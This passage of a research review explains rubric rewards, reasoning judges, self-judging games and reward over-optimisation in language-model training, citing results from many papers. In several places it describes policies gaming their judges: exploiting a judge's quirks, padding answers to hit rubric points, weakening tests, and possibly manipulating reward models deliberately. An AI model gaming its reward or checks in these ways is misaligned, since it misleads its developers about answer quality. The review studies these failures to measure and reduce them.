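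With the combined reward, 44% of groups contained answers with different scores, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward, and the search results improved by up to 6%. However, the computed part of the reward depends on whether the retrieved passages contain a known answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that partial credit helps than that a rubric can replace an answer key.

Designers have also changed how they combine the marks. Chen and colleagues describe systems that cancel the whole reward for certain failures, check each criterion with a program where possible and a judge otherwise, or give credit to the particular reasoning step that met a criterion. All of these systems are limited by a mathematical result they cite, which shows that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the list fails to capture.

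### How reliably judges mark a criterion

Rubrics make judging easier when their criteria are clear. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six AI judges mark the same answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the highest and lowest mark averaged 0.019 on questions with a single pass/fail criterion and 0.092 on questions with a single criterion of three or more levels. Stronger and weaker judges gave similar marks when they had a full rubric, but ability mattered on questions without one.

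Training needs a judge that takes little compute to run. Gunjal and colleagues found that judges of every size were better at telling a physician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy when they saw the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 26.7% when the judge used rubrics and 22.0% when it gave a plain score from 1 to 10. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the two methods gave almost the same result (25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% with the plain score).

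Judges agree less on criteria for more complex work. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the marks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave to research reports from three AI systems. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of marks, which is about halfway between chance and full agreement. They agreed most on the weakest system's reports (82.9%) and least on the best system's (75.4%). If that pattern holds more widely, a rubric's marks will become less dependable as the policy improves.

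Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote rubrics to make them clearer. For news summaries, the AI judges then agreed more with each other, but no more with human raters than before. On HealthBench, the rewriting had no detectable effect on agreement between judges, which stayed around 0.375 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

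The evidence on whether to mark criteria separately is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate marks to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. But *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting a rubric can reduce agreement with human scores. On an instruction-following task, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human scores when it used one overall rubric, but only 0.17 when it marked the parts separately. This may be because adding up the parts didn't match how people weigh them.

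*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a reference supported an answer. On one set of questions, all four judges were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate when they gave a single overall verdict than when they checked the answer piece by piece. On another set, checking piece by piece was at least as accurate. Scoring each part separately may work better when a task is a collection of independent facts, and worse when quality depends on how the parts fit together.

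Human experts can also lose information when they score with a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys judged answers written at known levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the correct order almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but their rubric scores barely recovered it. An AI judge also matched the attorneys' ordering better when it compared pairs. However, a preference between two answers doesn't include reasons or show whether either answer is good enough.

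### What training on rubrics gained

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO. They used about 20,000 medical questions for one set of runs and about 20,000 science questions for another. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. In the main baseline, the same judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Rubric rewards gave relative improvements over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

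That baseline had a disadvantage, because its judge never saw the reference answer from which the rubric was written. A smaller experiment separated the two advantages. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with reference answer | 31.7% |
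| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

The full method gained 12 points over the plain score. Showing the judge the reference answer without a rubric gained about 8 points, as did using a rubric written without the reference answer. If no expert or stronger model can supply a good reference answer, a developer could use only a rubric written without one.

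Training on the physicians' own criteria worked no better than training on the model's. This is slightly encouraging, because the physicians wrote the training and test criteria in the same way, so their criteria should have had an advantage if the policy had mainly learned the style of the test. But the scores differ by only about a point, and the model-written criteria drew on physician-approved answers, so they may have had much of the same content.

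RubricHub produced a much larger increase. Li and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen3-14B, before Alibaba had trained it to follow instructions. For each of a set of questions, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers, and the researchers kept the one with the highest rubric score if it scored above 0.6. They fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 of these answers, then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using rubric scores as the reward. They also tried each stage alone:

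| Model | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base version | 22.8 | 38.8 | 36.0 |
| Alibaba's own tuned version | 46.7 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers only | 44.4 | 45.8 | 66.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on rubrics only | 66.2 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Both stages | 69.3 | 58.5 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 85.7 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.3 | 90.8 | 81.5 |

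The rise from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench overstates the effect of the rubrics, because the starting point was a base model, which isn't trained to answer questions helpfully. Alibaba's tuned version of the same model scores 46.7, and the gain over that is about 23 points, which is still large. Most of this gain doesn't depend on copying GPT-5.1's answers, since reinforcement learning alone reached 66.2. But GPT-5.1 helped write the criteria, so some of its knowledge could have reached the smaller model through the rubrics.

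In creative writing, by contrast, reinforcement learning on rubrics alone left the model slightly behind Alibaba's version, and also behind the model that had only imitated the selected answers. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning gained 3.5 points. These results fit the idea that written criteria capture more of what makes medical advice good than of what makes a story good, although one benchmark isn't enough to establish it.

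### Whether a higher score means better answers

HealthBench also uses a model to score answers against a rubric, so it shares a weakness with the training method. A policy that learns to cover many points in case one of them is in the rubric will do well on both. In the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o mini scored the answers in both training and evaluation. If the policy learned to exploit a quirk of that model, doing so would also have raised its test score.

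The scores of larger models are another reason for caution. The trained 14-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 20 points on HealthBench but scored 32 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. Specialised training may have made the smaller model better at health conversations, which need clear advice and sensible warnings more than difficult science. Or Gemini's answers may have been equally useful but matched the criteria less closely. Physicians could test these explanations by comparing the two models' answers without seeing the criteria.

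People did check other parts of the process. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so a high score means the judge marked the answer as containing things physicians wanted. Gunjal and colleagues manually screened the worsened answers they used to test their judges. Li and colleagues compared human and AI marks on 940 criteria and found that, for models with at least 30 billion parameters, agreement with humans was roughly three quarters or more of the way from chance to full agreement. These checks support the criteria and the marking, but they don't show whether the answers contain errors that the criteria don't cover.

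GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key. The trained Qwen3-14B scored 58.5 on it, compared with 51.1 for Alibaba's version, and Gunjal and colleagues also found a modest gain. Rubric training can therefore improve knowledge or reasoning that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But both projects included science questions in their training, and Gunjal and colleagues chose theirs to match the benchmark's topics. The gains show that rubrics can teach material covered by tests with an answer key, and they are only indirect evidence about skills that such tests can't measure.

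### Checking rubrics against software tests

Code allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can score a program with a rubric and then run real tests on it. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), using 500 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix a real bug in a software project.

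An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explores the project's code and writes the rubric. It can search and read files but can't see the benchmark's hidden tests. The criteria cover whether the change is small and in the right place, does what the bug report asks, avoids cheating (such as weakening a test), and should run correctly. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model, GPT-5, then marks every proposed fix against the criteria without running any code, and the weighted average of those marks is the fix's score.

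A model writes more specific criteria when it can explore the project. Without access to the code, it might write a criterion that a fix "targets code paths handling relational operators". After reading the code, it can specify the method the fix should add and the class where it belongs. Removing this access lowered the success rate by 4.0 percentage points with one model's fixes and 1.4 with another's. In *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, Raghavendra and colleagues compare the process to a senior engineer's code review and present it as a form of scalable oversight.

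To test the rubrics, the researchers had a model write 16 fixes for each bug and used the rubric to choose one. With fixes from Qwen3-32B, picking at random solved 22.6% of problems, the rubric's choice solved 40.6%, and a perfect choice would have solved 51.4%. The rubric recovered about 62% of the gap between random and perfect choice, compared with about 50% for a judge that directly estimated whether each fix was correct and about 38% for tests written by Claude. With fixes from a stronger coding model, the rubric again did best, recovering about 56% of the gap.

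The scores also matched the real tests fairly well across all the fixes. When a fix that passed the tests was compared with one that failed, the rubric scored the passing one higher about 89% of the time. Most passing fixes scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. The failing fixes still did well on the criteria about cheating, so most of them seem to have been honest attempts.

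Writing these rubrics took much more ability than marking with them. Replacing GPT-5 as the judge with the smaller GPT-5 mini reduced the success rate from 54.2% to 52.6%, a difference within the margin of error. But when Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics instead of Claude, the rate fell to about 43%, not far above the 39.6% from choosing at random among the same fixes. A cheap model can therefore do the marking during training, provided that a strong model has written the rubric. Each rubric cost about 25 cents, and marking a fix cost about a third of a cent.

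The disagreements between rubrics and tests are harder to interpret. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because one part of the code passed an empty value that another part couldn't handle. A proposed fix that returned a dummy box of zero size whenever the value was missing passed all the tests but got a low rubric score. Among fixes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, 54% of the rubric's objections were useful, such as pointing out that the fix had missed the underlying cause. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. However, GPT-5 both gave the original marks and classified the objections, so the classification isn't an independent check.

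The original human fixes all passed the tests, yet they averaged only 0.82 on Claude's rubrics. The criteria were sometimes too strict about where a change should go, so good solutions that took another route lost points. This may do little harm when choosing among 16 fixes, because another good fix is often available. In training, however, the same criterion would push the policy away from a valid approach each time it appeared.

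Raghavendra and colleagues used their rubrics only to choose among finished fixes and left training to future work. A model that has never seen a rubric's scores is unlikely to find many of the rubric's gaps in sixteen attempts, but a policy trained on those scores for thousands of steps would have far more chances to find them.

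## Judges that reason before they score

A rubric's author has to anticipate what will matter in an answer. A generative reward model writes an analysis before it gives a score, so it can identify some of what matters as it reads. Developers can train such a judge with the same reinforcement learning they use for mathematics, if they have judging tasks with known answers.

### From a number to a written verdict

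The reward models in early RLHF output only a number, so researchers call them scalar reward models. In training, such a model scores both answers in a pair, and a standard formula, known as Bradley–Terry, turns the difference into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that a person would prefer A, and a lead of 3 points means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. Scoring takes little compute because the model reads the answer once and outputs one number. However, the model cannot work through a long derivation before scoring, and it gives no reasons for its score.

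A generative reward model is an ordinary language model acting as a judge. It reads the task, one or more answers and sometimes a reference answer, then writes an analysis and ends with a score or a choice. The policy is trained only on the score, but the analysis can make the score more accurate. If the reference answer to a mathematics problem is x² + x and the policy writes x(x + 1), the judge can multiply out the brackets and confirm that the two are equal. It can also check the steps before the answer, which a program that compares final answers doesn't do.

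A judge may reach different verdicts on the same answer, so developers can sample several analyses and average the scores or take a vote. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a general-purpose reward model that DeepSeek built to work this way. The 27-billion-parameter judge writes its own principles for the question, then critiques each answer against them. Each sample can produce different principles, so the vote combines several ideas of what a good answer needs. Adding a second model to guide the vote improved the results further. In comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek found that taking more samples could help more than using a larger judge.

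If a judge is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five verdicts will be right about 94% of the time. But the mistakes in five samples from one model aren't independent. If the model lacks the knowledge to spot an invalid step in a proof, it will probably miss the error all five times.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A judge can score each answer separately or compare several at once. Separate scores work well for mathematics because an answer is either right or wrong. With essays, it is often easier to decide which of two is better than whether one deserves a 7 or an 8. Comparison also suits GRPO, which uses only how an answer ranks against the others in its group.

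Comparing answers introduces order effects. Suppose essays A and B both deserve a 7, but the judge adds a point to whichever it reads first. Essay A then wins 8–7 when it is read first and loses 7–8 when it is read second. Averaging the two orders gives the correct result, a tie. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for long answers, because the judge favors the longer essay in both orders.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. With eight answers in a group, scoring each one separately takes 8 judgements. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Picking one answer at random and comparing the other seven with it in both orders takes 14. In a training step with 32 questions, separate scoring takes 256 judgements and comparing every pair takes 1,792, and the judge writes an analysis for each judgement.

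Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, tested these options at Meta. (RLLM is their name for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model.) They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. The same small model, without any extra training as a judge, scored the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then judged the trained policies on two benchmarks:

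| How the judge scored a group | Judgements for 8 answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One answer at a time | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each answer against one random answer | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every group of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

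On the hard prompts, the policy improved only when the judge compared every pair or every group of three. In creative writing, separate scores produced most of the gain, and the differences between the three kinds of comparison are within the margin of error. More judging therefore seems to help most on difficult questions, although this is only one experiment with a very small judge.

### Training the judge

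Developers need judging tasks with known answers to train a judge by reinforcement learning. They can take a mathematics problem, have a model write several solutions, and use a program to find one that is right and one that is wrong. The judge reads both, writes an analysis and picks one. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the right solution and 0 otherwise, so training reinforces analysis that leads to correct verdicts. Once trained, the judge can score answers that nobody has labeled as right or wrong.

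In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) created such tasks both from prompts whose answers a program can check and from prompts whose answers it can't. Their judges learned to list criteria, compare answers with a reference they wrote themselves, and recheck correctness. The reward depended on the verdict, so nobody had to specify these habits. J1 judges beat OpenAI's o1-mini on evaluation benchmarks, and on some they also beat DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Several other judges from 2025, including DeepSeek's and RM-R1, also learned by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues class RM-R1 among the methods that assess the steps of an answer as well as its result.

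Rewarding only the verdict is a weak check on a judge's reasoning. A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, and training will then reinforce whatever analysis it wrote. *EnGRICH* (2026) also scores the analysis. One model lists up to five points that a good comparison of the two answers should cover, without being told which answer is better. Another model, which doesn't see the judge's final choice, checks how well the rest of the analysis covers those points. The judge can then use this feedback to revise its analysis. This reduces the reward for a lucky guess, but it depends on the first model listing the points that matter.

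The approach assumes that judging skill carries over from tasks with labels to tasks without them, which seems plausible when the tasks are similar. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained a policy on unlabelled questions, using a reasoning judge to compare its answers. The policy's scores rose steadily during training on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning that have answer keys. But a judge that has learned to find errors in derivations hasn't necessarily learned what makes a story good or a research question worth asking, and tests with answer keys can't measure whether it has.

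### How RLLM compares with other rewards

Whitehouse and colleagues carried out the whole process, from training the judge to testing the policy. Their policy was again Qwen3-1.7B, but the judge was the much larger Qwen3-32B. They chose mathematics problems whose answers a standard checking program couldn't confirm. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B marked them right or wrong. After balancing the right and wrong solutions, the researchers had 18,774 examples.

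The judge saw one solution at a time and received a reward when its verdict matched the label. Its accuracy on solutions held back for testing rose from 70% to 81%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A second version, which also saw a reference answer, improved from 87% to 92%.

These judges then supplied the reward while the policy practised on 3,000 problems. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy with scalar reward models, untrained judges, the checking program and a small model built to compare answers with a reference. They tested every policy on five mathematics competitions with answers that are easy to check, and on physics problems with more complex answers, which OpenAI's o3 marked:

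| Source of the reward | Saw a reference answer | Mathematics average | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Scalar model, Athene (8 billion parameters) | No | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Scalar model, Skywork (8 billion) | No | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| Scalar model, AceMath (7 billion) | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | No | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Judge, Qwen3-1.7B | No | 38.8 | 17.8 |
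| Judge, GPT-OSS-120B | No | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Judge, Qwen3-32B | No | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Judge, Qwen3-32B after training | No | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Checking program | Yes | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Small answer-comparing model | Yes | 37.7 | 17.4 |
| Judge, Qwen3-32B | Yes | 41.2 | 18.3 |
| Judge, Qwen3-32B after training | Yes | 43.2 | 19.4 |

The trained judge raised the mathematics average by 8 points, while the best scalar model raised it by less than 1. The judge was about four times as large as the scalar models, which could explain part of the difference. But the ability to reason about a solution seems to matter more than size, since Qwen3-1.7B did better than all three scalar models despite being much smaller. The older Llama model did no better than the scalar models, so writing an analysis isn't enough if the judge reasons poorly.

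The comparison with the checking program favored the judge, because the researchers had chosen problems that the program couldn't check. When they trained on 3,000 problems that it could check, the program's rewards gave an average of 39.6, and the trained judge's gave 40.9 with reference answers and 41.2 without them. Whitehouse and colleagues report no error margins for these averages, so the judge may be no better than a program on problems that a program can check. But the judge can also be used on the harder problems that the program couldn't check. Training on those with the judge gave 43.4 without reference answers, which suggests that developers can benefit from problems that a program has to discard.

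The physics scores also rose, although the policy had practised only on mathematics. This is limited evidence that the judge's skill carried over to physics, because the judge scored only mathematics during the policy's training, and some of the judge's own training problems came from a collection that covers both subjects.

A more accurate judge did not always produce a much better policy. Without reference answers, training made the judge 11 points more accurate, but a policy trained with it scored only 1.5 points higher than one trained with the original judge. Adding reference answers made the trained judge another 11 points more accurate, but the policy's mathematics score didn't improve. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, one reason is that even a perfect judge can't help when the policy's attempts at a problem are all correct or all incorrect.

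Qwen3-1.7B, acting as its own judge, was right only 57% of the time, yet the policy gained 3.6 points. Many weak signals may add up over a long run, or practice may have improved the policy in ways that had little to do with the judge's verdicts. A run with random rewards would help separate these explanations.

Training with a moderately accurate judge can also make a model worse. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a larger Meta paper that includes RLLM, describes training a different model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems with complex answers. The model's average over several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8 when GPT-OSS-120B compared each answer with the reference, but fell to 9.5 when the small answer-comparing model from the table above did so. The small model had agreed with people on 83% of 168 difficult cases, against 95% for GPT-OSS-120B.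 Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even slight flaws in a verifier can badly damage training. But the same small model improved the policy in the RLLM experiment, so its effect must also depend on the model being trained and the problems.

### Why the judge has to know the policy

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter judge on solutions by a Llama model and another on solutions by Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the policy. Both copies became more accurate at judging the kind of solutions they had trained on. But the policies trained with them averaged 41.1 and 40.4 in mathematics, slightly less than the 41.9 of the policy trained with the untrained judge. Only the judge trained on the policy's own solutions produced a better policy, which averaged 43.4.

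The benefit of training the judge disappeared when the solutions came from a different model, even though the task was still to decide whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. This casts doubt on the assumption that a judge's training will carry over to new tasks, because going from judging mathematics to judging research plans would be a much larger change.

The policy also changes during training, so it may start making mistakes that are unfamiliar to the judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) describes this problem in scalar reward models, which become less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from the answers the reward models were trained on. It proposes retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs without collecting more human preferences. This keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's outputs but adds no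 new outside evidence about which outputs are better.

Training also failed when the judge was no more capable than the policy. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B as a judge in the same way, on its own solutions, but its accuracy rose only from 56.6% to 56.9%. The policy trained with this judge did slightly worse in mathematics than the one trained with the original judge (37.8 against 38.8), and worse in physics too. The researchers conclude that the judge needs to be substantially more capable than the policy. A developer can use a stronger judge when training a small model, but has none for its best model. The alternatives in that case are to help a weaker judge, for example through debate, or to let the model judge itself.

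### Models that judge their own work

In the experiment on ChatGPT prompts, Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers by comparing every pair. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 37.5 to 43.9, about the same as with the Skywork scalar model (43.0). On hard prompts it did better than with either scalar model tested. In creative writing it scored 14.7, well above the 8.4 it reached with Skywork but slightly below the 15.8 with Athene. So a model can improve a little by preferring its better answers, at least as judged by larger models. Whitehouse and colleagues left training judges for this kind of prompt to future work, so their results on open-ended tasks don't test whether a judge trained on labelled problems can score such tasks well.

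The judge in that experiment was a copy of the starting model, so its standard stayed fixed while the policy changed. If developers instead retrain the judge on its own verdicts, nothing corrects an error that the judge and the policy share. For example, if the judge scores confident answers slightly higher, the policy learns to write more of them, and the judge is then retrained on verdicts with the same bias. The reward can keep rising without any improvement in the answers. A self-improving system therefore needs some information that doesn't depend on its own verdicts.

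*Reward Engine* (2026), which concerns AI agents that use tools on open-ended tasks, tests a reward against a collection of known mistakes before using it. When a developer or a model repairs the reward, the repaired version has to pass all the earlier cases, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. The reward then stays fixed while it is in use, which prevents it from drifting to suit the policy. However, the tests can't guard against a type of mistake that isn't in the collection.

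In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead hide a fact in the task. Their method, SpyRL, resembles the party game "Who Is the Spy?" Five copies of a model perform the same task, such as summarising a government report. Four of them, the civilians, get the whole report, while the spy gets a version with 20% of the text blanked out. Each player then reads all five summaries and votes on which one the spy wrote. The program chose the spy, so it can check which votes are correct.

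A player earns 1 for a correct vote and 0 for an incorrect one, so the judging skill has a verifiable reward. The reward for the summary itself depends on how many votes it attracted:

spy's reward = −β × (votes for the spy − average votes per civilian)

civilian's reward = (β / number of civilians) × (votes for the spy − average votes per civilian) − λ × (votes for this civilian − average votes per civilian)

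The constants β and λ control the strength of the two kinds of competition. Suppose both are 1, the spy receives three votes, two civilians receive one each and the other two receive none. Civilians average 0.5 votes, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The reward is 0.125 for each civilian with one vote and 1.125 for each with none. The rewards add up to zero, and each player does best by writing a summary that nobody suspects.

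Wang and colleagues call the rewards self-verifiable, a term that fully fits only the reward for voting. In describing the algorithm, they label the reward for performing the task non-verifiable, because it comes from the players' opinions. The four civilians all saw the same text, so any vote for one of them is a mistake. Perfect voters would give all four the same reward, so the reward separates good civilian summaries from poor ones only by how often they mislead voters. The hidden fact therefore determines the voting reward directly but affects the reward for summaries only through the votes.

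To check whether players vote against worse outputs, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the outputs from 100 games in both summarising and story writing. Outputs with more votes ranked lower on average. This link makes more sense for summaries, where missing text leaves gaps, than for stories, because a writer who sees only part of a prompt can still write a good story. A player might also avoid suspicion by including details that prove it saw the full text, even if they don't improve the result.

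The trained models improved on measures outside the game. For government reports, the 4-billion-parameter model's score for overlap with reference summaries rose from 30.2 to 36.7. Ten doctoral students also ranked stories without knowing which model had written them, and preferred SpyRL's to the original model's on 80% of prompts from one collection and 85% from another. Human judgements are particularly useful here because a language model judge might share the players' preferences.

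A comparison with rubric rewards is harder to interpret. GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's stories 56% to 59% of the time when the rival model was trained with a 27-billion-parameter rubric judge, and about 48% to 49% of the time when the rubric judge was GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o may have favoured the model it had helped to train, so SpyRL could be closer to that model than the result suggests, or ahead of it. SpyRL also avoided the judging costs, which were about $200 for the smaller judge and $900 for GPT-4o.

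Wang and colleagues also ran the game with mathematics texts, where each player had to write a problem and solve it. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained without an answer key, gained an average of 9 points on seven mathematics and reasoning tests that have answer keys. But this training made the model worse at writing summaries and stories. GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the original model's 42% to 46% of the time, and its stories 41% of the time. Models trained on either summaries or stories, by contrast, improved somewhat at the other.

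## What happens when a model is trained hard against a judge

A developer can measure how often a judge agrees with experts on a fixed set of answers, but the policy's answers change during training. At first, most changes that raise the judge's score also improve the answers. As the policy runs out of such changes, more of the remaining gains in score come from the judge's mistakes, and over-optimisation begins.

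### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

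They tracked the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, which measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. A KL divergence of 10 means that a typical answer from the trained policy is about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely as it was before training. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the results of reinforcement learning well:

true reward = d × (a − b log d)

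The true reward is the gain over the starting model, and the logarithm is natural. A larger a means faster improvement, and a larger b means the improvement fades sooner. Gao and colleagues found the formula by trying several. It probably doesn't hold very close to the starting model.

The reward peaks where the slope of this curve is zero:

a − b log d − b = 0

log d = a/b − 1

d = e^(a/b − 1)

At that distance the gain is b × e^(a/b − 1). It falls back to zero when log d = a/b, about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. Beyond that, the trained policy is worse than the model it started from.

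If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and disappears when d reaches 7.39. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.48. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower b, while a stayed almost the same. A better judge therefore allows more useful training, but under this formula there is always a point at which training should stop.

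Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy starts writing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may have learned that longer is better without limit. The policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall. If a judge's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring answers would still improve true quality, though by less than the scores suggested, because some answers would score high by luck.

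In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The true reward then follows d × (a − b × d), which is similar to the formula for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

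A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion and exploited the reward model by about the same amount, which is mildly reassuring. However, Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and thought neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the formula may fail for models that can.

More data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K, the KL divergence allowed during training. They found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. Training much beyond K = log M adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises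 the highest achievable gain by only about 22%.

Aouad and colleagues proved a version of this law for a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent random draw. In their tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the proof assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen without any knowledge of the answers' quality. It doesn't cover training in which an expert grades the policy's latest answers and the judge learns from those grades.

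Gao and colleagues calculated how much such updates might help. If training covers the same distance in k stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the formula gives an extra gain of b × d × log k. In the example above, splitting the distance of 2.72 into four stages would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. They left testing it to future work.

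### Correcting the judge during training

Ye and Benton tested repeated correction in two settings. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for alignment research and planned the best first experiment that a researcher could finish in about a week, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The everyday judge in each setting was a copy of the model being trained, which is much cheaper to run than the expert.

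Training directly on the expert's grades added 18 points out of 100 for research plans, compared with the 39 already mentioned for stories. These gains set the 100% mark for performance gap recovered (PGR). The researchers compared them with several cheaper methods:

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the policy's instructions, without training it | 0% | 25% |
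| Training against the uncorrected judge | 8% | 39% |
| Revising the judge's prompt during training | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the judge on written feedback, smaller amounts | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the judge on written feedback, larger amount | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

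Training against the uncorrected judge improved stories by about 3 points and research plans by about 7. Even these gains relied on the expert, which graded the policy every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the version from just before the expert's grades began to fall. Without these checks, a developer would see only the judge's rising score and might train well past that point.

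To revise the judge's prompt, Ye and Benton showed the expert model ten pieces of work with both the expert's and the judge's assessments. The expert model then wrote a rubric to bring the judge's scores closer to its own. For stories, they generated 20 rubrics and used the three whose scores best matched the expert's. They trained for 50 steps at a time, had the expert grade 100 new stories after each stage, and revised the rubric if the expert's grades had clearly fallen. The whole run used about 3,000 expert grades, mostly to choose rubrics and detect over-optimisation.

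The first revision helped the story writer, but later ones added little. The gain was much smaller than Gao and colleagues' calculation would suggest, probably because the judge, even with a new prompt, agreed less with the expert after several hundred steps of training than it had at the start. For research plans, revised rubrics did no better than the plain prompt, which had already recovered 39%. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable judge may benefit less from explicit guidance.

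Some prompts gave the judge complete examples of the expert's grading instead of a rubric. With some of these prompts, the judge agreed well with the expert at the start, but the policy over-optimised against them faster than against rubrics. Sometimes the expert's grades fell even while the judge's scores were still positively correlated with them. This may be because quality can collapse suddenly when answers become incoherent or far too long. In one run, the stories grew very long and began switching between languages.

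Fine-tuning the judge worked better. The researchers trained it to reproduce the expert's written assessments, then repeated this every few hundred steps on new work from the policy. In the smallest story run, the judge learned from 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more at each update. Each run started with a large batch because small amounts of feedback could initially make the judge worse.

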